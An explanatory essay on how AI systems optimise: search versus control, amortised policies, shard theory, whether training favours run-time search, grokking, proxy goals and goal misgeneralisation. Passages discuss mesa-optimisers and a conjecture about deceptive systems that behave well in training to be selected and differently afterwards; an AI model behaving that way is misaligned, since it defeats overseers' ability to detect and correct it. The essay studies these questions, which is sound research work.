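In the LessWrong essay *Selection vs Control*, the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two things people mean by "optimization process", search and control by feedback. Demski calls search "selection", a term that also covers natural selection. A search can try out a candidate, see how good it is and discard it, and only the final choice matters. A controller acts, senses what happened and acts again, with no trial runs, so every action has consequences.

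A system can have a separable goal without planning. A thermostat, for example, is a controller that compares the temperature of the room with the number on its dial and turns on the heater when the room is too cold. It doesn't compare alternative actions, but its goal is about as separable as a goal can be, since anyone can change it by turning the dial, without altering the heater.

A heat-seeking missile is also a controller, but its goal is harder to locate. If its circuits simply turn it toward the strongest source of heat, nothing inside it represents the aircraft it is supposed to hit, and a burning flare can draw it away. A missile that stored the target's position and calculated each turn from a formula would have a separate goal, but it still would not search.

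*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build a route planner, which is to map every street and intersection and then run a search algorithm over the map. The user enters a destination, and the same map and algorithm work for any other. The search relies on the map being accurate, so if a bridge has closed and the map still shows it open, the planner may send a driver there even though it is working as designed.

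Most trained policies work differently. (A policy is whatever turns a system's observations into actions.) Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, explains the difference by asking when the optimisation happens. A *direct* optimiser computes the best response afresh in each new situation, as a chess program does when it searches possible moves. In simplified notation, it chooses

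$$a = \arg\max_{a'} U(s, a')$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a'$ ranges over the available actions and $U$ is the value of taking an action in that situation. An *amortised* optimiser learns from a collection of situations $s_i$ and good responses $a_i$. Training looks for the settings $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$ that bring its answers closest to the good ones:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i), a_i\big)$$

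Here $L$ measures how far an answer is from the good response. In a new situation the system just computes $a = f_{\phi^*}(s)$. "Amortised" comes from spreading a large initial expense over many later uses.

The direct optimiser uses a formula containing the value $U$ every time it acts. The amortised optimiser's final formula does not contain $U$, because $U$ was used earlier to determine which responses counted as good. A system trained by trial and error has no list of good responses, so rewards correct it instead.

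Millidge argues that direct and amortised optimisers also behave differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough time and computation, a direct optimiser can do something quite unlike anything it did before. An amortised optimiser depends on how well its learned function generalises, and he thinks present networks cannot generalise arbitrarily far beyond their training data. However, he allows that training might produce a direct optimiser inside the learned function if search were the best way to get the right answers. A network's structure alone does not determine whether it optimises directly, particularly when a language model reads its own output as input for its next steps.

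Many systems combine these methods. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses trained networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and its search starts from those suggestions. In a match it also acts as a controller, since it cannot take back a move. According to Millidge, psychological research suggests that people combine methods too. They rely almost entirely on stored responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, but can plan when a task is new and difficult and they have the energy.

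### Many values or one objective

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how messy goal-directedness arises in people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as context-activated influences on decisions. Pope and Turner call these influences "shards".

The summary explains how a shard might form. A person sees a friend smile, and her brain's reward system responds. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such episodes, such thoughts come more readily in similar situations, and she has a friendship shard. In terms of base and mesa-objectives, reward is the score, and the scoring produced the shard. She now wants her friend's company, which is different from wanting reward.

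A shard can influence plans as well as immediate reactions. Someone with a strong friendship shard may spend weeks organising a reunion, and several active shards may favour different plans for the same evening. Under the theory, people do plan, but what they plan for varies with context and with what brought them reward in the past.

Millidge considers shard theory a description of amortised agents, and contrasts it with an older picture of advanced AI, which he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a direct optimiser of unbounded power. In that picture, a single planner pursues a single objective, so safety depends entirely on the objective. Defenders of the single planner can argue that it is simpler. An agent made up of many learned influences needs a separate piece for each kind of situation and a way to resolve conflicts, whereas a planner needs one objective and one general method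 for reaching it. The simpler design does not necessarily use less computation, so efficiency may favour either one. Some critics of shard theory also argue that learned habits are a poor model of highly capable systems, which would need explicit goals like those people have when they deliberately concentrate on something.

Carlsmith gives a related reason to expect planning. We want AI systems to do many kinds of work and adapt to new obstacles, and explicit reasoning about means and ends suits this better than brittle heuristics do. This is a reason to expect a general planner, but it leaves open how many goals the planner serves. A route planner accepts any destination the user enters, and a more general planner could likewise serve friendship at one time and an appetite for cookies at another. To conclude that the system has a single objective, we must also assume that something weighs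 all its aims against each other consistently. People are a reason for doubt, because they can plan for almost anything, yet nobody has written down a single objective that they pursue.

Shard theory has the opposite weakness, because without an independent way to identify shards, a theorist could explain any behaviour after the fact by naming a shard for it. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* quotes Pope and Turner's definition, "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events", and proposes an algorithm to find shards in neural networks. The algorithm would look for patterns that recur across the weight updates from reward-based training, and count each pattern as a shard. The proposal is untested, and storing enough updates from a large network would take a lot of memory. Even if the algorithm found such patterns, researchers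 would still have to show that each one influences decisions in the contexts the theory predicts.

### Telling the cases apart

The most direct test for a separable goal is to change the goal and see whether the system's skills still work. A thermostat and a route planner pass easily. For a trained network, researchers first have to find the goal, and the network may not have one that they can separate from its skills.

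*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports such an attempt on a network that steers toward cheese in a maze. The researchers identified eleven channels (groups of internal signals) that seemed to track the cheese, and edited them to send the network to other squares. They measured the probability that the network would take the path to each chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and only 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The network's goal was partly separable, since they could redirect it without retraining. But moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

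Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a clearer separation in a network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random routes through Manhattan. The network receives a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues found what they call a goal compass, a set of signals in the network that encodes the direction from a simulated taxi's current intersection to its destination. When they set the compass to another direction, the taxi drove that way, with a median deviation of 18 degrees over 12 moves. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

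Changing one internal signal also changed how directly the network pursued its destination, from extreme wandering to nearly the shortest path. But the training data gave this network a different destination on each ride, so it needed to represent destinations separately from streets. A network always trained on one goal would have less need for a separate representation of that goal, and we shouldn't assume that it has one.

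Another test is whether the system still reaches its goal when it meets an unfamiliar obstacle. A thermostat, which relies on feedback, can handle some obstacles but not others. If someone opens a window in winter, it keeps the heater on longer and may hold the room at the right temperature. If an electrician has swapped two wires so that the heating signal starts the air conditioner, the thermostat will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. A planner with a correct model of the wiring could send the other signal to start the heater.

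Vafa and colleagues used detours as obstacles for networks that generate street routes. A network they trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its routes. That rate fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. A conventional planner would have computed a new route after each detour. They also reconstructed the maps implied by the networks' outputs, which included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. They concluded that the networks had not learned a coherent map.

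Beckmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the network trained on random routes. They found that it represented the intersections accurately, and they found good evidence that it also encoded the streets between them. In their detour test, each move had a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability, until the taxi had only just enough moves left to reach its destination. The network produced an illegal turn on about a quarter of these rides. No single detour was especially disruptive, but repeated detours left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, which almost never happened in training. The network's signal for the taxi's current position then weakened. Because the network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, the signal for a wrong intersection could become stronger than the correct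 one, and the network then produced a turn onto a street that did not exist at the taxi's actual position. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made the network's moves legal much more often.

We therefore have to look at how a system fails at an obstacle, because failure alone doesn't show that it lacks a goal, or even a map. The maze agent that sought red objects instead of doors had the wrong goal. The taxi network tried to drive down streets that did not exist because it had lost track of where it was.

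A third approach is to vary the time available for a decision. A chess program that searches can examine more lines in an hour than in a second, and its choice may improve, whereas a network that makes a single fixed-length pass does not benefit from extra time. If more time helps, that is evidence of run-time search or some other ongoing calculation, though it does not show what the goal of that calculation is.

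An experimenter could distinguish one objective from many shards by changing the surroundings while keeping the available options and the relevant facts the same. An ideal agent's choices should stay the same, since its beliefs about the outcomes have not changed, while a system with context-dependent values might start pursuing something else. It is difficult to change the context without giving the system useful information. The smell of cookies may activate a person's desire for them, but it is also evidence that the cookies are fresh, which would be a good reason for an ideal agent to want one too.

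## Does efficiency favour search at run time or stored rules?

People who argue about whether evolution or training will produce a planner or a set of stored rules often appeal to efficiency, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. One measure is a program's description length, the number of bits needed to specify it. Another is the amount of computation the program uses each time it runs. Making a program shorter often makes it slower. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) gives the extreme example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort a list of ten items.

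### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues explain how a preference for short programs could favour run-time search even when training never varies. Suppose training scores a program on finding its way through one long, complicated maze. The program could store the correct turn at every junction. To use invented numbers, if the route has a million junctions with two ways on at each, the list takes up a million bits. A program that can solve any maze might fit in a few thousand bits, since it only has to try passages, keep track of where it has been and back out of dead ends. A selection process that strongly favours short programs would pick the general solver, which would also work in mazes that training never included. If the route had only ten junctions, the list would need just ten bits, and the same process would pick the list.

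Penalising running time has the opposite effect. The stored list gives each turn in one step, while the solver may spend most of its time in dead ends. If every step lowers the score, it is better to work out the route once, during training, and store it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that penalising description length favours mesa-optimisers, which search at run time, and that penalising running time disfavours them.

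Whether search or stored rules are more efficient also depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so a program that plays it doesn't need search. If the labels on a set of images are random, there is no pattern that a shorter program could use, so a classifier has to store them. Chess and Go have far too many positions to store, but the same general method, search guided by heuristics, works in every position.

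### Dividing the work between training and run time

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model, which leaves out program length. It measures *optimisation power* in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies to one. Reaching a given standard of performance takes a minimum number of bits, which can come from either the training process or the trained system.

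Let $N$ be the number of different situations the system may face, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The system's own search supplies $x$ bits in whatever situation it is in, and building a system that can search that well uses up $f(x)$ of the training bits. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning heuristics. Training has to divide these among all $N$ situations, while the system can spend all $x$ of its bits on the situation at hand. Each situation therefore gets a total of

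$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. The model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest, with $f(x)$ no greater than $P$.

As an invented example, suppose $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$. Training cannot use more bits than it has, so $x$ can be at most 100. A small increase in $x$ raises the second term by the same amount and lowers the first by $2x/N$ times that amount. The two effects balance when $2x/N = 1$, so the best $x$ is $N/2$, or 100 if $N/2$ is greater than 100.

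| Situations ($N$) | Best $x$ | Bits per situation from training | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations, training can tune the heuristics for each one so well that search adds almost nothing. With a thousand, heuristics alone would supply only 10 bits per situation, and it is best to use the whole training budget to develop the ability to search.

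To account for the time search takes, suppose each bit of search lowers the score by $\lambda$. We then maximise $(P - x^2)/N + (1 - \lambda)x$, and below the cap the best $x$ falls to $N(1 - \lambda)/2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the best $x$ for a hundred situations drops from 50 to 25. For a thousand situations, it stays at the cap of 100 until $\lambda$ passes 0.8. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty cancels the benefit of search, and training should put everything into heuristics however varied the environment is.

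The model probably exaggerates the case for search, because real situations have a lot in common. A rule against giving away the queen, for example, helps in very different chess positions. When rules carry over like this, the effective $N$ is much smaller than the number of situations. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model and admit that $N$ is vague, since one can divide an environment into situations more or less finely. They also assume that $f$ doesn't depend on $N$, reasoning that a search procedure looks much the same wherever one applies it. They note that the amount of computation a real system can do before it has to answer also limits $x$.

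### A fixed computing budget

That second limit is central to Vendrov's objection. He thinks the argument from short programs fits human programmers better than gradient descent. A programmer's time costs more than a computer's, so she looks for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly, which is often an explicit search. Deep learning starts with fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's example allows 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within those limits. Search uses computation and memory that could instead run better heuristics. A strong preference for short descriptions could make up for this, but Vendrov doubts that gradient descent has one.

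An ordinary training loss does not penalise computation, but a fixed compute budget still makes $\lambda$ effectively greater than zero, because any layer that search uses to evaluate candidate plans is unavailable for other work.

*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the company Conjecture, explains why run-time search is especially demanding in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer passes its input up through a fixed stack of layers, and information never flows back down, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. A conventional search program stores its scoring routine once and calls it thousands of times, but a transformer that needed the routine ten times in a row would have to learn ten copies of it, in different layers. This repetition removes much of search's main advantage, its short description.

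Vendrov limits his claim in three ways. It applies only to systems that evaluate several candidates before choosing, so training might still produce controllers, including ones that represent a desired outcome internally, as a thermostat does. It may also fail in environments with few regularities for heuristics to exploit. If every maze is random, the system has to explore anyway, and even a slight preference for simplicity could lead training to favour search. Finally, he accepts that evolution, unlike gradient descent, favours shorter descriptions, because a brain has to grow from a genome.

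His example of skill without search is AlphaStar, which he thinks is very unlikely to evaluate many possibilities before it acts. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, evaluates tens of thousands of positions before it picks a move.

### What counts as search

Vendrov was attacking, among other arguments, one from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Wentworth had argued that training would favour a search process with a simple objective over a collection of rules for particular situations, because the search process is more compact. This is also an argument against shard theory. Wentworth replied to Vendrov in August 2022 that listing actions and evaluating each one is only the crudest kind of search. He uses "general-purpose search" to mean any procedure that accepts a goal from a broad class and returns a plan for achieving it.

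Search of this kind can be more efficient than Vendrov's argument suggests, partly because it is recursive. Planning a trip abroad, for example, includes the smaller problem of planning how to get to the airport, and one compact procedure that accepts different goals can solve both. It can also build its own heuristics by *relaxing* a problem, which means ignoring some of the constraints. A route planner can ignore the layout of the streets, measure the straight-line distance from each intersection to the destination, and use these distances to decide which streets to try first. Relaxation works on many kinds of problem, so training would not have to supply a separate heuristic for every goal.

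Vendrov answered that people working on hard problems directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, which he wouldn't call very search-like. He also pointed out that Wentworth's definition seems to include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method for solving linear equations that computes the answer without trying candidates. Another commenter asked whether a lookup table would count too. Wentworth said it would not, because it solves only a small number of problems. Vendrov decided to call what he had meant "selection", the term in Demski's essay.

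Much of the dispute was therefore about what "search" means. A network might take in a goal, break it into subgoals and rarely consider more than one complete plan. Wentworth would call this a typical case of search, and Vendrov would say it hardly searches at all, but they could agree on everything the network does. Someone could also replace its goal while keeping the rest of the network, as in clean goal-directedness. Vendrov's argument gives little reason to think that training will avoid producing such a network.

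They also disagree about whether gradient descent does in fact favour compact programs. A commenter argued that it does, because simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights. Suppose a network has 100 weights that can each be 0 or 1. If a behaviour depends on only ten of them, the other 90 can take any values, so $2^{90}$ settings produce it. A behaviour that depends on thirty weights has $2^{70}$ settings, about a million times fewer, so training that starts from a random point is more likely to end up with the first. Vendrov replied that this argument works only if many settings produce the same behaviour. In a network made of a single matrix, each setting produces a different behaviour, and in general no description of that behaviour is shorter than the matrix.

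### What small steps can reach

Gradient descent can fail to find a program that is efficient by every measure. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it finds a program only if there is a path to it along which performance improves more or less steadily. Search may be hard to reach because much of its machinery might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. For example, a planner that can generate options but cannot compare them does no better than guessing. Heuristics improve performance one at a time, so a network that has learned half of the useful rules may already score well.

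But the parts of a planner can be useful separately. Predicting an opponent's next move improves simple rules of play, and looking one move ahead helps a system even if it can't yet look two ahead. One commenter on Vendrov's essay expected networks to end up with a large store of heuristics that makes a small amount of search very efficient.

Training a network to predict people could also lead it to search at run time. People plan, so reasoning about planning helps the network predict what they will do or write. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could then use the same mechanism to make its own plans. They also expect larger networks, and networks with some form of memory, to be more likely to contain a search procedure that training can find.

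### The genome as a bottleneck

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of data, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it may favour run-time search, which is a compact way to get complex behaviour. Vendrov agrees that evolution selects for short descriptions, but this makes human planning weaker evidence about what gradient descent will produce, because gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Both essays accept that machine learning could have a similar funnel. For example, a system trained to design the architectures of many others would need a single compact policy, and training spread across many computers with slow connections might also have to keep descriptions short.

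Pressure to keep the genome short cannot be the whole explanation for human planning, since plants and digger wasps also grow from genomes. Hubinger and colleagues say that evolution has had to keep the policies of plants very simple, so a short description can produce either a search or a few fixed rules. It can also produce a learning procedure, which then gives a brain far more rules than the genome could have specified. An experienced bond trader's instincts, for example, never had to fit in her genome. Pressure on the length of the genome might therefore favour good learners without favouring planners.

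A commenter objected that people could hardly have been so successful without search. Vendrov attributed more of human success to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a large scale. The commenter replied that culture and search could both be important. That seems right, and if so, we can't infer from our species' success how much of human behaviour comes from search.

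### Whether the smallest circuit can search

Selecting only for low computation might rule out search completely. Hubinger and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they label speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The intuition is that if a search always ends in the same answer, one can remove the search and wire in the answer.

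Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) examines a related conjecture by Paul Christiano, that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. (A deceptive system behaves well in training in order to be selected, and may behave differently afterwards.) Hubinger argues that the conjecture could fail when the tasks are varied enough, as in a set of tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". A circuit with built-in solutions needs more gates for each additional task, whereas a circuit that learns from the data can handle them all. If each stored solution took 1,000 gates and the learner took 10 million (both invented numbers), the learner would be smaller for any set of more than 10,000 tasks.

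The smallest circuit for the whole set would then contain a learner, which searches for a model that fits the data. The pressure to be small applies to the learner but not to the models it finds. On some task the learner might find a deceptive model, which the circuit would run.

Hubinger gives a conditional formal proof that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. It combines a set of tasks on which the smallest circuit is deceptive at least once into a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. A commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception, or the assumption that the circuit searches. The conclusion therefore depends on whether there are natural tasks for which the smallest circuit learns and sometimes learns something deceptive.

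Another commenter doubted that there are tasks for which the fastest program searches at run time. He argued that we use machine learning to recognise images because we can't write the program directly, but that the fastest program would already contain the right heuristics and would only have to work out which task it faced. Hubinger replied that he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would fail there, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to do better. Nobody has settled the question for natural tasks.

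### Grokking and the size of the weights

Vendrov observes that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed and selects for a low *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It therefore does not select for the smallest circuit. Researchers have studied the effects of the norm in grokking, a phenomenon that Power and colleagues reported in 2021. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. If training continues long enough, it suddenly begins to get the new ones right. The usual task is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 50 makes 37.

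Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to competition between two circuits inside the network. One stores the answers to the training examples. The other calculates answers with trigonometric functions, and so works for new sums as well. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

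where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of the weights. The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, which takes larger weights. The second term, known as weight decay, penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. A circuit is efficient in this sense if it gives confident answers with small weights. The network learns the memorising circuit first because that one is faster to learn. Once the calculating circuit has begun to form, training can lower the total by strengthening it and weakening the other.

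Memorising another example takes more weight, while a circuit that calculates already gets the new example right. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorising would be more efficient for small training sets and calculating for large ones. They trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that memorising became less efficient as they added examples. They also took networks that had learned to add and trained them further on a small part of the same data. Below a critical amount of data, the networks went back to memorising and lost the ability to do other sums, although nothing in the data contradicted what they had learned. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move this threshold. Of 200 runs with slightly more data than the estimated threshold, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums, as they would if the two circuits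 were about equally efficient.

As in the maze, a list is more efficient when there are few cases, and a general method when there are many. But the general method here is not a search, because it evaluates no alternatives, and both circuits run in the same fixed number of layers. Grokking is therefore evidence that a penalty can lead gradient descent from stored answers to a general calculation, but not that it leads to run-time search. It also shows that gradient descent can move between two very different solutions when it can build the second gradually while the network still uses the first.

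Later experiments disagree about whether weight norm causes the transition. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that once a network has memorised its data, training with weight decay approximately minimises the norm while keeping the training loss at zero. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found across 293 runs that the delay before generalisation was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, as expected if training has to shrink the weights by a steady percentage per step until the general solution takes over. Their formula for predicting the delay in advance was wrong by 35% on average. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that six differently built networks all began to generalise near the end of a long fall in weight norm.

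However, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a network grokked modular addition without weight decay while its norm was rising. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why this is rare. They argue that without a penalty such as weight decay, training leads to rounding errors in the step that turns the network's scores into probabilities, and these errors stop further learning. When they fixed that step, networks grokked without any penalty.

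Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also observed grokking with no weight decay and rising norms, and concluded that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential. However, their networks learned from the outputs of another network that had already grokked a similar task, which may have substituted for weight decay. Without this teacher, the networks needed weight decay to grok within 15,000 steps, even with the fix from Prieto and colleagues.

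Weight decay therefore speeds up grokking and often causes it, but it is not always necessary. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged this in 2023 and called their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent is itself slightly biased towards the more efficient circuit.

Efficiency in this sense also doesn't determine how much of the network the winning method occupies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition and changed only how the training procedure distributed its corrections among the neurons in one layer. The method effectively occupied about 154 of the layer's 256 neurons with the usual procedure, and about 254 when every neuron got a correction of equal size. The networks used the same trigonometric method in both cases, and their accuracy on new sums differed by about two percentage points.

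### When a model can write out its reasoning

The fixed-budget argument applies to a network that answers in a single pass. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are language models that write intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of them, before they answer. They write these steps in tokens (words or parts of words), and each token becomes input for the next pass through the model's layers. A hypothetical model with 100 layers that writes 5,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to 500,000 layers of computation in sequence.

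This weakens both objections to search in a transformer. The number of layers no longer limits the number of steps, and the model can rerun a learned routine for every token instead of needing a separate copy for each use. The text also serves as memory, so a model can write down a plan, find a fault in it and try another. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would favour mesa-optimisers, because it gives a system more time to finish its computations.

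In the toy model, writing out steps raises the run-time limit on $x$. Suppose a single pass allows at most 20 bits of search, with $P$ and $f$ as before. With a hundred situations, each gets 116 bits under this limit and 125 without it. With a thousand, each gets 29.6 bits under the limit and 100 without it. Longer reasoning should therefore help most when tasks are highly varied.

How much of the extra computation a model uses depends partly on how heavily training penalises it. If a developer rewards only correct answers, $\lambda$ is zero up to the maximum length. If the developer also deducts points for length, $\lambda$ is positive, and training will favour answering familiar questions directly from stored rules. Written reasoning also passes little information from one step to the next, because a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a token, and a choice among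 100,000 tokens carries less than 17 bits.

A long chain of reasoning need not involve search. Long multiplication and Gauss–Jordan elimination take many steps without comparing alternatives. A model searches in Vendrov's sense only when it proposes several options and chooses between them, and even then it may use stored heuristics to propose and judge them.

Training can also turn the results of a search back into stored rules. AlphaZero trains a network to imitate the moves its search picks. Vendrov expected that this network does no search when it plays alone, but thought it might go wrong in similar ways in unfamiliar positions. Developers can likewise train a language model to immediately give the answers it first reached by long reasoning, which makes it an amortised optimiser in Millidge's sense.

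## How limited computation makes proxies cheaper than the objective

Training can also save a planner work by giving it a goal that is easier to plan for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To see why she shouldn't stub her toe, she would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers her chances of reproducing twenty years later. A real child avoids stubbing her toe because it hurts. Ancestors who disliked pain left more descendants, so she inherited the dislike and doesn't need to know how it helps her reproduce.

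A proxy is something that accompanied the base objective during selection and is easier to detect or pursue. Avoiding pain and liking sweetness are proxies for inclusive fitness. Hubinger and colleagues describe adopting a proxy as doing computation in advance. A planner that pursues food, company and freedom from pain doesn't have to infer at run time what serves its fitness, so it has more computation left for planning and can't get that inference wrong. The proxy can be slightly wrong, because better plans can make up for the mismatch, but its causal link to the base objective has to be fairly stable. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, where the inference is harder and more proxies are available.

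One could object that selection could store a shortcut as a belief rather than as a goal. A child who cared only about her genes would watch her step just as carefully if she were born believing that stubbing her toe is bad for her genes. Similarly, Shannon's chess program counts a queen as nine points without working out each time how a queen helps it win. Saving computation therefore explains why a system would store shortcuts, but not why the shortcuts would replace its goal.

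Hubinger and colleagues give two further arguments that partly fill this gap, the first of which is about description length. Early humans could not have learned from observation that DNA existed, so to pursue fitness they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and everything that affects its spread. The genome can specify food and pain more briefly because they are closely related to what the senses detect. More generally, many objectives agree with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere, and some of them are probably simpler than the base objective.

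The other argument is about the order in which abilities develop. Gradient descent strengthens a new component only if it helps the current network. A planner that pursues food has to predict which actions lead to food. To pursue fitness by way of food, it also needs a model of how food affects fitness, which is useless until those predictions work. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect planners to become good at pursuing proxies first, and perhaps to become better aligned with the base objective later. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that a planner's computation divides neatly into such parts.

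Hubinger and colleagues call penalising running time a "double-edged sword". The penalty makes planners less likely to arise, because following stored rules is faster than planning. But it also makes the planners that do arise more likely to pursue proxies, because working out what serves the base objective takes time.

### Proxies on a budget

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose a planner's score is

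$$\text{score} = \text{fit} \times \sqrt{\text{computation left for planning}}$$

where *fit* measures how well its goal matches the base objective. The square root means that each extra unit of planning helps less than the one before. A planner that pursues the base objective directly has a fit of 1, but it uses 70 units of computation to infer what serves that objective. A planner that pursues a proxy has a fit of 0.9 and skips the inference. With 100 units, the direct planner has 30 left and scores √30, or about 5.5, while the proxy planner scores 0.9 × 10 = 9. The direct planner scores higher only above about 368 units.

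Now add a stored rule that scores 8 without any planning.

| Units available | Stored rule | Proxy planner | Direct planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 6.4 | cannot finish its inference |
| 100 | 8 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 8 | 18 | 18.2 |

If a developer cut the limit from 400 units to 100, hoping to get rid of planners, she would still get a planner, but with a worse goal. The stored rule would score highest only if she cut the limit below about 79 units.

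If a distribution shift then reduces the proxy's fit to 0.3, the proxy planner scores only 3 with 100 units, and direct pursuit would be better even on that budget. But selection has already given the planner its goal, and the planner has no reason of its own to change it. If the fit fell below zero, pursuing the proxy would do harm, and more computation would increase that harm. At a fit of −0.3, the score would be −3 with 100 units and −6 with 400. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly warns that when planners predict consequences well but misjudge their value, better predictions make them more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

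The example also assumes that the direct planner repeats its inference for every decision. If it could remember its conclusions and spread the 70 units over ten decisions, it would have 93 units left for each and score 9.6, which is higher than the proxy's score. The argument for proxies is therefore strongest for systems that can't store their conclusions.

### A bird that cannot see far enough ahead

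In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether a limited planner does better with a goal that differs from its designer's. They simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, but getting a worm can take eight. If it plans fewer than eight, it sometimes can't foresee any worm, and then it moves at random.

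Sorg and colleagues searched for a better goal for each planning depth. They let the bird value both worms and actions it hadn't recently taken in its current position, which made it explore systematically when no worm was within its planning depth. At every depth, the best such goal did at least as well as valuing worms alone, and at some depths it helped as much as planning two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, valuing worms alone was optimal. The other goals also made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, since it ignored its goal.

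In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see the worm only when it was on the same square. Sorg and colleagues report the average number of worms eaten per step. Over 200,000 steps, those averages come to about 2 worms for a bird that valued only worms and about 1,200 for one that moved at random. With the best combined goal, which weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as food, the bird ate about 14,900. A bird that kept track of where the worm might be ate about 23,100.

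In the first experiment, the best goal changed with planning depth while the world stayed the same, which is direct evidence that limited computation can favour a goal other than the designer's. Sorg and colleagues found these goals by simulating many candidates and comparing the results, but a training process would have to find them by itself. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) showed how it might do this in small steps, with a method that adjusts an agent's goal as the agent gains experience. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) treats evolution as a search of this kind, which favours the inborn rewards that lead to reproductive success across a range of environments.

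### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In trained networks, proxies can cause *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent had only ever earned it by reaching the coin.

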